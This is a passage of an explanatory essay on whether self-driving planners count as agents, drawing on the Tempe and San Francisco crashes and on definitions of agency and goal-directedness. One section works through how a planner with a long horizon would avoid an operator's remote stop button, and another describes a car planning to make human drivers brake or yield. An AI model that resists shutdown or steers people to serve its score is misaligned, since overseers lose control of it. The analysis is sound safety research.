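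The software changed its label for the woman repeatedly. Radar first identified her as a vehicle. The laser scanner labelled her "other" at 5.2 seconds before impact and "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. The label alternated between the two several times from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds, then became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. After every change, the software had no record of her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left of the car. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, when it labelled her an unknown object partly in the way. The right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict their path from their speed, but only if it continuously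 identified them as pedestrians.

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The software had recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds earlier, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had designed the software to withhold planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to take over. After that second, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared if this would prevent the collision. If not, it was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without using maximum braking to reduce the force of the impact.

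Someone watching the car on an earlier drive, as it stopped for people at crosswalks, might have said that it wanted to avoid people. To predict behaviour from such a description is to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. In Tempe the predictions would have gone wrong at several points:

| Situation | What "it wants to avoid people" predicts | What the system did |
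|---|---|---|
| A person crosses the road ahead | It slows down once her movement towards its lane is visible | It discarded her earlier positions at each new label and kept its speed |
| A collision is about to happen | It brakes at once | It withheld planned braking for a second |
| It can no longer avoid the collision | It brakes as hard as it can | Its design called for a warning and a gradual slowdown |

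A defender of the description can reply that the car wanted to avoid people but didn't believe that this object was a person. People with good intentions, like the man with the pistol, make similar mistakes. This reply accounts for part of the first row, but a driver who changes her mind about whether a shape is a car or a bicycle still remembers that it has been moving sideways. The defender could describe the trade-off in the second row as a further preference for avoiding needless hard braking. The third row is difficult to reconcile with any strong preference for avoiding harm to people, since a slower impact injures them less. PDM-Closed's scoring formula, by comparison, gives every collision with a pedestrian a score of zero, whatever the speed. Braking would have ranked higher under the rulebook in which Censi and colleagues measured harm by kinetic energy.

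A higher collision cost would not have made the car brake earlier. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no predicted path crossed the car's, so the forward model contained no collision and the cost did not apply, whether it was 1,000 or a billion. By then the car could not stop in time within the system's limits on braking and on how quickly braking builds up. From 45 miles per hour, stopping within those limits takes about 42 metres, so the car has to start braking just over two seconds before it would reach the obstacle.

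Uber's engineers therefore made other changes. The NTSB reports that the revised software used an object's movement history when predicting its path, and could brake automatically to make an unavoidable crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but this is Uber's own claim about a rerun of a crash it had already studied.

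The software's design was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. A bystander who blamed the crash on what the car wanted would miss these other causes.

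### San Francisco, October 2023

The software in Tempe failed to predict a collision. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car misread its own collision with a pedestrian. The car was operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in another vehicle had hit the pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. It stopped, then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

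When Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, it explained that the collision detection system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane after some collisions so that it wouldn't block the road or cause a second crash, and it applied that response here. The recall update would make the car stay where it was after a crash of this kind.

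Saying that a car "wants to avoid people" implies that it will not move with a person underneath it. Attributing a false belief to the car defends that description better here than in Tempe. If the car "believed" that something had struck its side, as its software had identified, and "wanted" to clear the road, then pulling over was a sensible safety measure.

But anyone predicting the manoeuvre this way would have needed to know how the collision detection system had classified the impact. A witness on the pavement could see a woman under the car and would naturally have assumed that the car's software had registered her too. Engineers could find the classification in the car's data, and then they needed only the rule that linked side impacts to pulling over to predict what the car would do.

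## Whether the planner is an agent or only an optimiser

A navigation app, much like a driving planner, compares possible paths and picks one that scores well. The app shows its choice to a driver, while the planner sends its choice to a controller that turns the wheels. In the critique that prompted the LessWrong post, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that this difference separates a tool from an agent.

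### Showing a plan and carrying it out

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two instructions each. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely consequences and other actions that score well, whereas an agent carries out the action. The tool has no instruction to maximise the parameter, so Karnofsky considers it a category error to say that the tool "wants" anything, and he sees no reason to expect it to deceive its user. He also thinks that, in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from whatever follows it.

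PDM-Closed hands a finished trajectory to a controller. Engineers could unplug the controller and project the trajectory onto the windscreen for a human driver to follow, without changing the forward model, the scoring formula or the solver. By Karnofsky's definition, the planner would then be a tool, and plugging the controller back in would make the whole car an agent. Whether the system counts as a tool or an agent therefore depends on how the planner is connected to the car, so examining the planner alone can't settle the question.

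Karnofsky had discussed this connection a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published, Tallinn warned that a program which only makes predictions is unstable in the sense that anyone can write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries out the answers. The two together are a powerful optimiser. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up as a master, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Google had announced in October 2010 that it was testing self-driving cars. The replanning loop in such a car is a master program in Tallinn's sense.

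Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* with two arguments that bear on cars. First, he argued that a program that plans and a program that acts are more alike in their internals than in their behaviour, because both need a model of the world and a way to search for good plans. Second, he argued that "display the plan" sounds harmless only because it is in English. Written as mathematics, it might become an instruction to model the user and choose the explanation that changes the user's beliefs in some desired way, so the program would be optimising its effect on the user.

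Whether an app's display optimises over its user depends on what the app scores. Suppose the ring road takes 20 minutes, or 40 for the half of drivers who miss a confusing exit, and the road through town takes everyone 25. An app that scores each route on the assumption that the driver follows it will show the ring road. An app that predicts what drivers will do after seeing each route will compare an average of 30 minutes with 25 and show the road through town. That is better advice, but the same method would also favour a false warning about a road closure if the app could issue one and it made the driver skip a coffee stop. Drexler (2019) makes the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he holds that optimising for results favours manipulating the client's decisions, but optimising for results given a particular action does not. Karnofsky's app, as described, scores routes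 by distance and likely traffic, so the danger Yudkowsky raises doesn't arise for it, though it could for a more ambitious app.

A car that executes its own plans doesn't need to display them, but the argument that systems that act and systems that only advise are similar inside still applies. If Uber had used the Tempe software only to warn a human driver, the software would still have discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it relabelled her. But Yudkowsky was worried about components that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planning method and a way of explaining plans. PDM-Closed doesn't need to explain its plans. For the other three, it uses a scoring formula, a constant-speed forecast and a comparison of fifteen candidates. Engineers can check all three, so this planner avoids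 much of the difficulty that Yudkowsky foresaw in a general one.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a car doesn't ask for permission before it applies stability control. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts more generally that agents will displace tools, partly because human approval is slow. PDM-Closed, for example, takes 91 milliseconds to produce a plan. If a person needed one second to approve each plan, an infinitely fast planner would shorten the cycle by only 8%. Gwern adds that people want to arrive without driving more than they want good advice about routes, and that people become less reliable at checking a machine as they come to trust it, as the distracted operator in Tempe illustrates.

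Drexler disagrees with Gwern's wider forecast. He sees agents as one class of product among many, with no special role in technical progress. For driving, Gwern is probably right about what companies will sell. Gwern also argues that apps such as Google Maps and Waze already act on the world, because many drivers follow their routes and change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. This is true, but an app can cause a traffic jam without having searched for a way to cause one. If its model assumes that its advice doesn't affect traffic, its route scores leave out the congestion that the advice will create.

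### Searching and steering

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a distinction in *Selection vs Control* that doesn't depend on whether a human approves the plan. Selection means trying out options, comparing them and keeping the best. Control means steering a single course of events that nobody can rerun. He gave examples but no precise formal definition. One example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards more heat. *Control vs selection*, a later post, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport you anywhere in space and back, so you could find the target by visiting places until you reached the right one.

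In the pedestrian-crossing example, the solver performs selection because it can evaluate keeping speed, calculate a cost of 10, and discard that option without putting anyone at risk. The car performs control because it passes the crossing only once. Replanning runs selection inside control, about ten times per second. Selection and control can also occur separately. The calculation that aims the cannon selects an elevation but steers nothing. A car with the fixed rule "correct half of your distance from the lane centre" steers exactly as the one-step planner in the lane example does, but it compares no options.

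Joar Skalse makes a similar point about the word "optimiser" in *Two senses of “optimizer”*. Some optimisers solve a mathematical problem, as a linear program solver does, and others act on their surroundings to bring about a result, as people do. He notes that the difference isn't one of power, since the solver might be better than a person at solving linear programs. A reader objected that no solver is purely mathematical, because it runs on a physical computer that affects the world, and that it could turn into the second kind of optimiser through side effects or a gradual widening of its job. The reply was that Skalse's distinction doesn't assume a sharp boundary between the program and the world.

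Running a driving planner does affect the world. PDM-Closed spends 91 milliseconds on a problem, and a car at 10 metres per second travels 0.9 metres in that time. But the planner scores all fifteen candidates in every cycle, whichever of them wins, and no score depends on how long the calculation takes. The solver could choose between candidates by the side effects of its own calculation only if those effects differed between candidates and the forward model predicted them. The objection therefore doesn't make this solver an agent, but it is a good reason to check whether a new design could work this way.

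Two other well-known definitions of an optimiser differ on whether a system's internal workings matter. Evan Hubinger, co-author of an influential 2019 paper on learned systems that optimise, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he and his co-authors call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of options according to some objective. PDM-Closed fits this definition exactly, but the car with an enormous table of trajectories in place of a cost function doesn't, even though it drives identically.

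Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its behaviour alone. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. The car meets this definition with either kind of software. If a gust pushes it 0.4 metres from the lane centre, the one-step planner brings it back to 0.2 metres, then to 0.1. A navigation app meets the definition only in combination with a driver who follows its directions, because the app can recalculate the route after a wrong turn but can't move the car.

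Whether a solver meets Flint's definition depends on how it works. A solver that improves a trajectory by small adjustments will recover if a memory error alters its current guess, at least if the altered guess lies in the same valley of the cost function. PDM-Closed calculates fifteen scores once and picks the highest. If an error overwrote the winning score before the pick, nothing in the cycle would restore it. Its solver therefore optimises in Hubinger's sense but is not an optimising system in Flint's.

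### Definitions of an agent

The standard textbook definition of an agent is very broad. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Their standard example is an automated taxi. Its sensors include cameras and a speedometer, its actuators include the steering wheel, accelerator and brakes, and they judge it by how safe, fast, legal and comfortable its trips are. They also use the taxi to explain why an agent might need a utility function. Many routes reach the destination, so the goal of arriving can't rank them, but some are quicker or safer than others.

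A navigation app also fits this definition if putting a route on a screen counts as acting. Russell and Norvig accept such cases, remarking that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They intend the notion of an agent to help analyse systems, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

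*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases agency on three properties, each a matter of degree. They are affordances (the actions open to a system), intelligence (its ability to acquire and use knowledge) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome in the environment to another when everything else is equal). The paper's example of goal-directedness is a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. A model that only learns to predict how often things happen has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its makers arbitrarily gave one category twice the weight of another.

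Under this definition, the planner's preference for avoiding collisions comes from *h*, which stays in the car's software from one cycle to the next, as Bengio and colleagues require of a goal. The general-purpose solver minimises whatever function it receives. If an engineer gave it minus *f*, the same code would return the trajectory with the highest cost, which might well include a collision. The car also has affordances (steering and braking) and some knowledge of roads. Bengio and colleagues treat autonomous driving as an example of a narrow agent, which people might be able to operate safely because its abilities and actions are limited to one domain. They also warn that someone could turn their own proposed non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, as in Tallinn's example.

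Dennett's intentional stance can be applied to a system whatever its parts. It means treating the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Dennett contrasts it with the design stance, which predicts from how a system is meant to work, and the physical stance, which predicts from physics. The cannon calculation doesn't need the intentional stance, because the formula gives the answer. For a pedestrian who knows nothing about the software, "it has seen me and wants to avoid me" may be the best available way to predict what an approaching car will do, although that prediction would have been wrong in Tempe and San Francisco. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, mentions the common objection that the only goals involved belong to the human operator. He agrees for calculators and compilers but thinks the intentional stance is increasingly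 useful for AI agents.

*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a "device" directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour, the probability that the system is one or the other. In a simplified version, an observer watches a car at ten different crossings, each with three options. The "device" description is a table of past choices, which has no entry for a new crossing and so gives each option a probability of 1/3. The "agent" description is a cost function, which gives a probability of 0.9 to the option it ranks best. If the car takes that option every time, each crossing multiplies the odds in favour of "agent" by 2.7, and ten crossings multiply them by about 20,600. An observer who initially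 thought "device" a thousand times more likely would end up with odds of about 21 to 1 for "agent".

The result would be different if all ten crossings were identical, because the simpler rule "always slow down" would predict the car at least as well. The same comparison can also separate two solvers. The cannon solver counts as a device because a short formula predicts all its answers. No such formula exists for a solver that handles arbitrary traffic scenes, and "it finds a low value of *f*" may be the shortest accurate description of it. An observer who can see *f* might therefore classify that solver as an agent, even though it doesn't move anything.

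Another measure asks how well a particular goal explains a system's choices. Matt MacDermott and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the idea in words: a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis of optimising that function predicts it well. For a single decision with *n* options, the formula is

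goal-directedness = max over β of E[log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

*d* is the option that the system takes, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. π_β is an imperfect optimiser that takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best option. The measure uses the β for which π_β best predicts the system's behaviour, and compares that prediction with random guessing. The measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness because π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility.

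At the crossing, the utilities of keeping speed, slowing down and stopping are −10, −4 and −8. A planner that always slows down scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the maximum for a choice among three options. One that picks at random scores zero. The solver that samples slowing down only half the time, and otherwise makes the car stop, scores 0.20 bits, with a best β of about 0.21. This solver always picks the highest-utility option it examined, so its low score comes from a limited search, not a weaker preference.

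Rajcic and Søgaard criticise behavioural measures for confusing a system's goals with its abilities in this way. They also describe a partial remedy by Tom Everitt and others, who first estimate what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve. If an observer counted only the options in each batch, the sampling solver would score 1 bit when it chose between two options and 1.58 bits when it chose among three, for an average of 1.29 bits.

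The measure can also distinguish between goals if the planner is observed in varied enough situations. At the first crossing, a utility function that rewards only slowing down explains the planner's choice as well as the coded cost function does, and both score 1.58 bits. At the quieter crossing, where collision risks are lower, the planner keeps its speed. Over the two crossings together, the coded cost function still scores 1.58 bits per crossing, but the function that rewards slowing down scores only 0.08.

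In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Levine gives the example of a thermostat whose output someone wires to an air conditioner. When the room gets colder, the thermostat sends its signal for heat, which now turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. The thermostat moves the room towards its target temperature only under the original wiring.

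The one-step planner in the lane example, which corrects half the car's offset at each step, does no better by itself. If a mechanic reversed the steering, a car 0.2 metres off-centre would move to 0.3 metres, then to 0.45, and leave the lane. If the steering instead lost half its strength, the old rule would still reduce the offset by a quarter at each step. But the best command under the planner's own cost would now be 0.4 times the offset, and the planner would keep using 0.5, so it would fail the test even though the car stayed in the lane.

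The planner passes the test if its forward model is updated when the car changes. When engineers enter the new steering response, or the software estimates it while driving, the same solver and cost function produce a new control rule. Kenton and colleagues recognise that the result can depend on whether the system is taken to include its designers. Their example thermostat fails on its own but passes when considered together with its designers, because they would have built it differently if they had known that its actions would have different effects.

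Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showing that a system that responds well to enough changes of this kind must have a causal model of its surroundings, and that an observer who knows its utility function can work out that model from its choices. At the pedestrian crossing, suppose an observer knows that the collision cost is 1,000 and gradually shortens the delay caused by stopping. The car switches from slowing down to stopping when the cost of stopping falls to 4. The two options have equal costs at that point, so 3 + 1,000*p* = 4, and the planner must be using a collision probability *p* of 0.001 for slowing down. The theorem doesn't establish how, or even whether, the system represents the model internally.

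Applied to a solver, a navigation app and a complete car, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Solver alone | Navigation app | Whole car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: executes its plan | No | No | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Only if reading *f* and returning *x* count | Yes, if displaying counts | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence | No, since the preference comes from *h* | Weakly, since it can only display | Yes, within driving |
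| Dennett: beliefs and desires help to predict it | Hardly | Sometimes | Often for bystanders, less for engineers |
| Orseau, McGill and Legg: an objective predicts it better than a rule | Not for the cannon, possibly for traffic | Yes, over varied trips | Yes, over varied scenes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: optimising *U* predicts its choices | High for *f* | High for predicted travel time | High for the coded cost, if the search is thorough |
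| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have different effects | Yes in the simulator, no on the street | Yes if roads change, no if drivers react differently | Only to changes that reach its forward model |

The LessWrong post claimed that a solver isn't agent-like but that a solver with sensors, actuators and an updated model can be. Karnofsky's definition and that of Bengio and colleagues support both claims. The definitions based on prediction support the second claim, which covers cars, but can also count a solver alone as an agent, because they depend on which description works and not on whether anything moves. None of these definitions requires consciousness or feelings, so calling the car an agent in any of these senses doesn't imply that it has experiences.

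### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Several results in the table are conditional, usually on something that the observer has to decide. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It starts from four conditions for agency, which are that a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. To check each condition, the observer has to commit to something that the system itself doesn't settle. The paper calls these four commitments together a reference frame.

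The one-second delay before braking in Tempe shows how much it can matter where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is only the software, it failed to act, but if it includes the human operator, the software was giving the operator time to take over and the operator failed to do so. On the source of actions, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' statement that their test is relative to the variables in the causal model. A model with one variable for the pedestrian and one for the brakes shows only that braking follows her movement. The test needs another variable for what braking achieves, so that someone can change that effect and see whether the car responds.

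Goals are relative because behaviour alone doesn't determine a utility function, so an observer needs some principle for deciding which goals to consider. Whether a planner adapts depends on what counts as a change. PDM-Closed produces a different trajectory for every scene but always uses the same rule to produce it, so it is adaptive only if a change in trajectory is enough.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work. They also call the commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong. An engineer repairing the software has a reason to draw the boundary around it, and an investigator trying to prevent the next crash has a reason to include the operator. These choices depend on a purpose, but some clearly serve it better than others. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that observers might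 choose frames by how well they predict or explain.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measure only captures how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse that may or may not want cheese runs around a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so random wandering looks the same as a determined search. The equivalent for a car is an empty road, where careful and reckless driving are equally good at avoiding pedestrians. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero here, because π_β is random for every β when all the utilities are equal. Zero seems to be the right answer for that road, because the situation offers no evidence of a goal. An observer can get evidence by adding a pedestrian.

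Their point about granularity is harder to answer. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Uber's car raised a similar question. Someone who had watched it stop for people at crosswalks could have concluded that it avoided all pedestrians or only those at crosswalks, since its behaviour fit both descriptions. The difference mattered in Tempe, where the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

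Inspecting the system's internals doesn't easily settle the question either, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment has little bearing on a coded planner, since an engineer can open the file that contains *h*. It also tested only one way of reading very simple networks, so it is weak evidence that no method could find a goal in a network.

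The best reply to both papers is that a measurement can be relative to a frame and still be objective within it. A car's speed depends on whether it is measured against the road or the lorry alongside, but two people who agree to use the road will get the same figure. Similarly, an engineer can draw the boundary around the software, treat braking as the decision, and compare "avoids pedestrians" with "avoids pedestrians at crosswalks" by simulating a person crossing 50 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Whether the software brakes doesn't depend on the observer, and the result counts against one of the two descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

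The reply works only if observers fix the frame before they see the results. Otherwise they can redraw the boundary or redefine the goal until they get the answer they want. Even when the frame is fixed in advance, scores from different frames aren't comparable. A perfect optimiser scores 1.58 bits if the observer counts three options and 3.9 bits if the observer counts PDM-Closed's fifteen, even though it may drive the same way in both cases.

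Traffic also makes some frames very hard to use. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the maze, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and note that the calculations then grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Two cars merging into one lane depend on each other in the same way. PDM-Closed forecasts other vehicles' movements independently of what the car does, so a model with a single decision-maker describes its calculation exactly. For a planner that predicts how other drivers will react to it, an observer would also need to model those drivers, including what they expect the car to do.

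## Which goals and means the planner can be said to have

People use "the car's goal" to mean the destination the passenger sets, the cost function the engineers write, or an instrumental goal of the planner. The cost function has terms for things like progress, comfort and collisions. An instrumental goal is an intermediate state, such as driving a metre to the left of the centreline, that the planner brings about because it lowers the function's value. "It wants to get to the airport" could refer to any of the three, and each would lead us to expect different behaviour from the car.

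### Destination, cost terms and means

In PDM-Closed, the destination affects only the map search that produces the centreline. The score measures progress along that line over the next four seconds, or 40 metres at 10 metres per second, and has no term for reaching the destination. If the map search picked the wrong airport, the planner would follow the wrong line and score just as well.

An engineer can tell a cost term from an instrumental goal by checking whether the planner still pursues it when it no longer helps achieve anything else. Suppose PDM-Closed moves a metre to the left because a parked scooter blocks the centreline. If the engineer deletes the scooter from the scene, moving left no longer improves progress, so the planner has no reason to do it. Engineers want the planner to stay more than 0.95 seconds away from a collision because near misses sometimes turn into crashes,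 but the score awards 5 of its 12 points for the margin itself, so the planner would give up some progress to keep it even in a simulation where no near miss ever became a crash.

So something the engineers want only as a means can be an end for the planner, and short horizons often make this necessary. A car that has to turn left in 300 metres should get into the left lane early, but a four-second simulation stops long before the turn, so no candidate scores better for changing lanes. The engineers have to run the centreline through the left lane or add a penalty for being in the wrong one. The lane change is then part of what the planner's score measures, although for the passenger it is only a means of reaching the destination.

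### Self-preservation and the off-switch

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He begins with the drives of such systems to model and improve their own operation. A later version of the argument on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that understood this would have a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival.

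A planner's goal of reaching its destination would lead it to resist being switched off only under several further conditions. Its forward model has to include the switch and predict that using it would raise the cost. That increase has to fall within the planner's horizon, and one of the planner's options has to change the chance that someone uses the switch. A bystander might overlook these conditions and infer that the car will resist because it wants to arrive and can't if someone switches it off.

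PDM-Closed meets none of these conditions. Its forecast contains no off-switch, and every simulation assumes that the car will follow the candidate for the full four seconds, so no candidate can score better by making a shutdown less likely.

Adding the switch to the model might not change the behaviour either. Suppose an operator with a remote stop button stands beside the road, and there is a 50% chance that she will press it if the car drives past. A side street avoids her at an extra cost of 3. Each second switched off costs 1, counted up to the planner's horizon. With a four-second horizon, driving past has an expected cost of at most 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the car drives past. Once the horizon exceeds six seconds, the planner chooses the side street. With a ten-minute horizon, the expected cost of driving past is 300, so the planner would accept a much more costly detour to avoid the operator.

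The engineers could remove this reason for avoiding her by stopping the delay clock whenever she stops the car. That works if the clock counts only delay compared with normal driving. If it counts all travel time, the planner would gain by getting itself switched off, because each second of driving adds 1 to its penalty and time spent switched off adds nothing.

Real planners protect the car by including a cost term for crashes, but that term doesn't cover every threat to the car. PDM-Closed's collision term, for example, ignores crashes in which another vehicle hits the stationary car from behind. If the car is waiting at a red light and a lorry is about to run into it this way, the term gives the planner no reason to pull forward, whereas a system that valued its own survival as a means of arriving would have one.

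Omohundro's other drives require further premises. Self-improvement requires options that change the system, but PDM-Closed chooses only among trajectories. Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals. In the transcript *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he gives the example of a chess player whose makers also want it to play checkers, so it has to decide how to weigh the two games. In PDM-Closed, the engineers set the weights themselves, giving progress 5 points and comfort 2.

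Omohundro limited his claim to sufficiently advanced systems, so a driving planner isn't a counterexample. It does show that minimising a cost isn't enough to produce the drives he described. His wording suggests that designers must remove or withhold something to prevent self-protection. This planner, however, would show no self-protection unless its engineers added a switch to its model, options that affect the switch, and a longer horizon.

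### When a system can gain by controlling something

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives these conditions a general form using a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision, at least one is its utility, and the others are features of the situation. Arrows into the decision show what the system knows when it chooses.

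They distinguish two ideas that "it would like to control this" can confuse. A variable has value of control if the system could do better by setting it freely. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain through the effect that its own decision has on that variable. For the second idea, their theorem says that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable *X* if and only if a chain of arrows runs

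decision → … → *X* → … → utility

The chain makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the effects along it might be too weak to matter or might cancel out. Without a chain, there is no incentive, whatever numbers are chosen.

The definition behind the theorem concerns what would happen if the decision stayed the same but *X* took the value it would have had under a different decision. Suppose a planner is choosing when to change lanes as another driver approaches in the next lane. Waiting for her to pass has a cost of 6. Merging in front of her has a cost of 2 if she brakes. If she keeps her speed, a 0.05 chance of a collision with a cost of 1,000 raises the expected cost of merging to 52.

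If the forward model predicts that the other driver will brake when the car merges, merging has a cost of 2 and the planner merges. The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares this with a merge in which she has the speed she would have had if the car had waited. That merge has a cost of 52, so merging is worthwhile partly because it changes her speed, and the planner has an instrumental control incentive on her speed. If the model instead assumes that she keeps her present speed whatever the car does, merging has a cost of 52 and the planner waits. Her speed is then the same under both decisions, so substituting one speed for the other changes nothing and the planner has no such incentive.

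The real driver might brake in either case. Everitt and colleagues assume that the arrows show the environment's actual causal structure, and their results concern decisions that are optimal in that environment. A planner optimises *h*(*g*(*x*)), so we have to draw the arrows that exist in *g* to predict its choices. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), similarly limits control incentives to variables that the agent can influence within the model, for the sake of prediction.

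| Variable | Does the trajectory change it in the forward model? | Does it change the coded cost? | Incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another driver's speed, with a constant-speed forecast | No | Yes | No |
| Another driver's speed, with a forecast of her reaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The off-switch, for PDM-Closed | No | No | No |
| Traffic an hour away, for PDM-Closed | No | No | No |

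Traffic an hour away affects the travel time that a navigation app scores, so it has value of control, and the app's routes would score better if the roads were empty. But if the app assumes that its advice doesn't affect traffic, there is no arrow from its decision to the traffic, and it can't gain by clearing the roads. Saying that the app "wants less traffic" is therefore true in the first sense, but it's a poor way to predict what the app will do.

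Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition. PDM-Closed can make the driver behind it brake hard, and may do so regularly, but her braking is a side effect if it doesn't improve the planner's score. The criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and their results cover only a single decision. They also say that causal diagrams struggle to express relationships that change over time. Finding out which arrows belong in a diagram is usually difficult, but it is easier for a planner because engineers wrote the forward model or can test it by changing the trajectory and seeing which predictions change.

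### Other drivers as part of the plan

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, added the arrow from the car's plan to another driver. They start from the observation that cars which predict other drivers' paths and then stay out of the way tend to drive defensively. Their planner treats the human driver as an approximate maximiser of her own reward function, whose weights they estimated by inverse reinforcement learning. For each plan **u**_R that the robot car considers, it predicts her response and then scores the two together:

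**u**_H\*(**u**_R) ≈ the response that maximises the human's reward, given **u**_R

**u**_R\* = the plan that maximises the robot's reward, given that she responds with **u**_H\*(**u**_R)

The car merged in front of a human driver, predicting that she would brake. According to a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, if the car models her as a moving obstacle, it plans conservatively and merges behind her instead. The car also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had coded signals for these situations, and the model has no concept of communication.

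But some of the effects on people were part of the robot's reward. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), a summary by one of the researchers, says that the car backed up when the person going first would increase its reward. The person going first was therefore a coded goal, and the planner found only the means, which was reversing. When the car merged to reach its own goal faster, the person's braking was a means to that goal. The first case shows that a planner can find an unexpected way to influence someone when its designers ask for that influence. The second is closer to Omohundro's argument, because the planner influences someone to achieve something else.

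The researchers also had people drive in a simulator alongside the robot car. According to Dragan, the results suggested that the robot earned significantly more reward when it planned with the model of human responses than when it treated the person as an obstacle. This is evidence that real people responded roughly as the planner needed. Because the experiment measured the robot's reward, and drivers in a simulator don't risk injury if they fail to brake, the results aren't evidence that people were safer or found the car pleasant to drive beside.

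A bystander's description of this car in terms of goals works well. "It wants to get in ahead of her and expects her to brake" predicts that the car will merge, while the more mechanical description of a device that keeps clear of moving objects predicts that it won't. At an intersection, "It wants her to go first" predicts the outcome, though it probably wouldn't lead anyone to expect the car to reverse. These goal descriptions work because the planner contains a score for the result, which corresponds to the goal, and a model of how the other person will react, which corresponds to the expectation.

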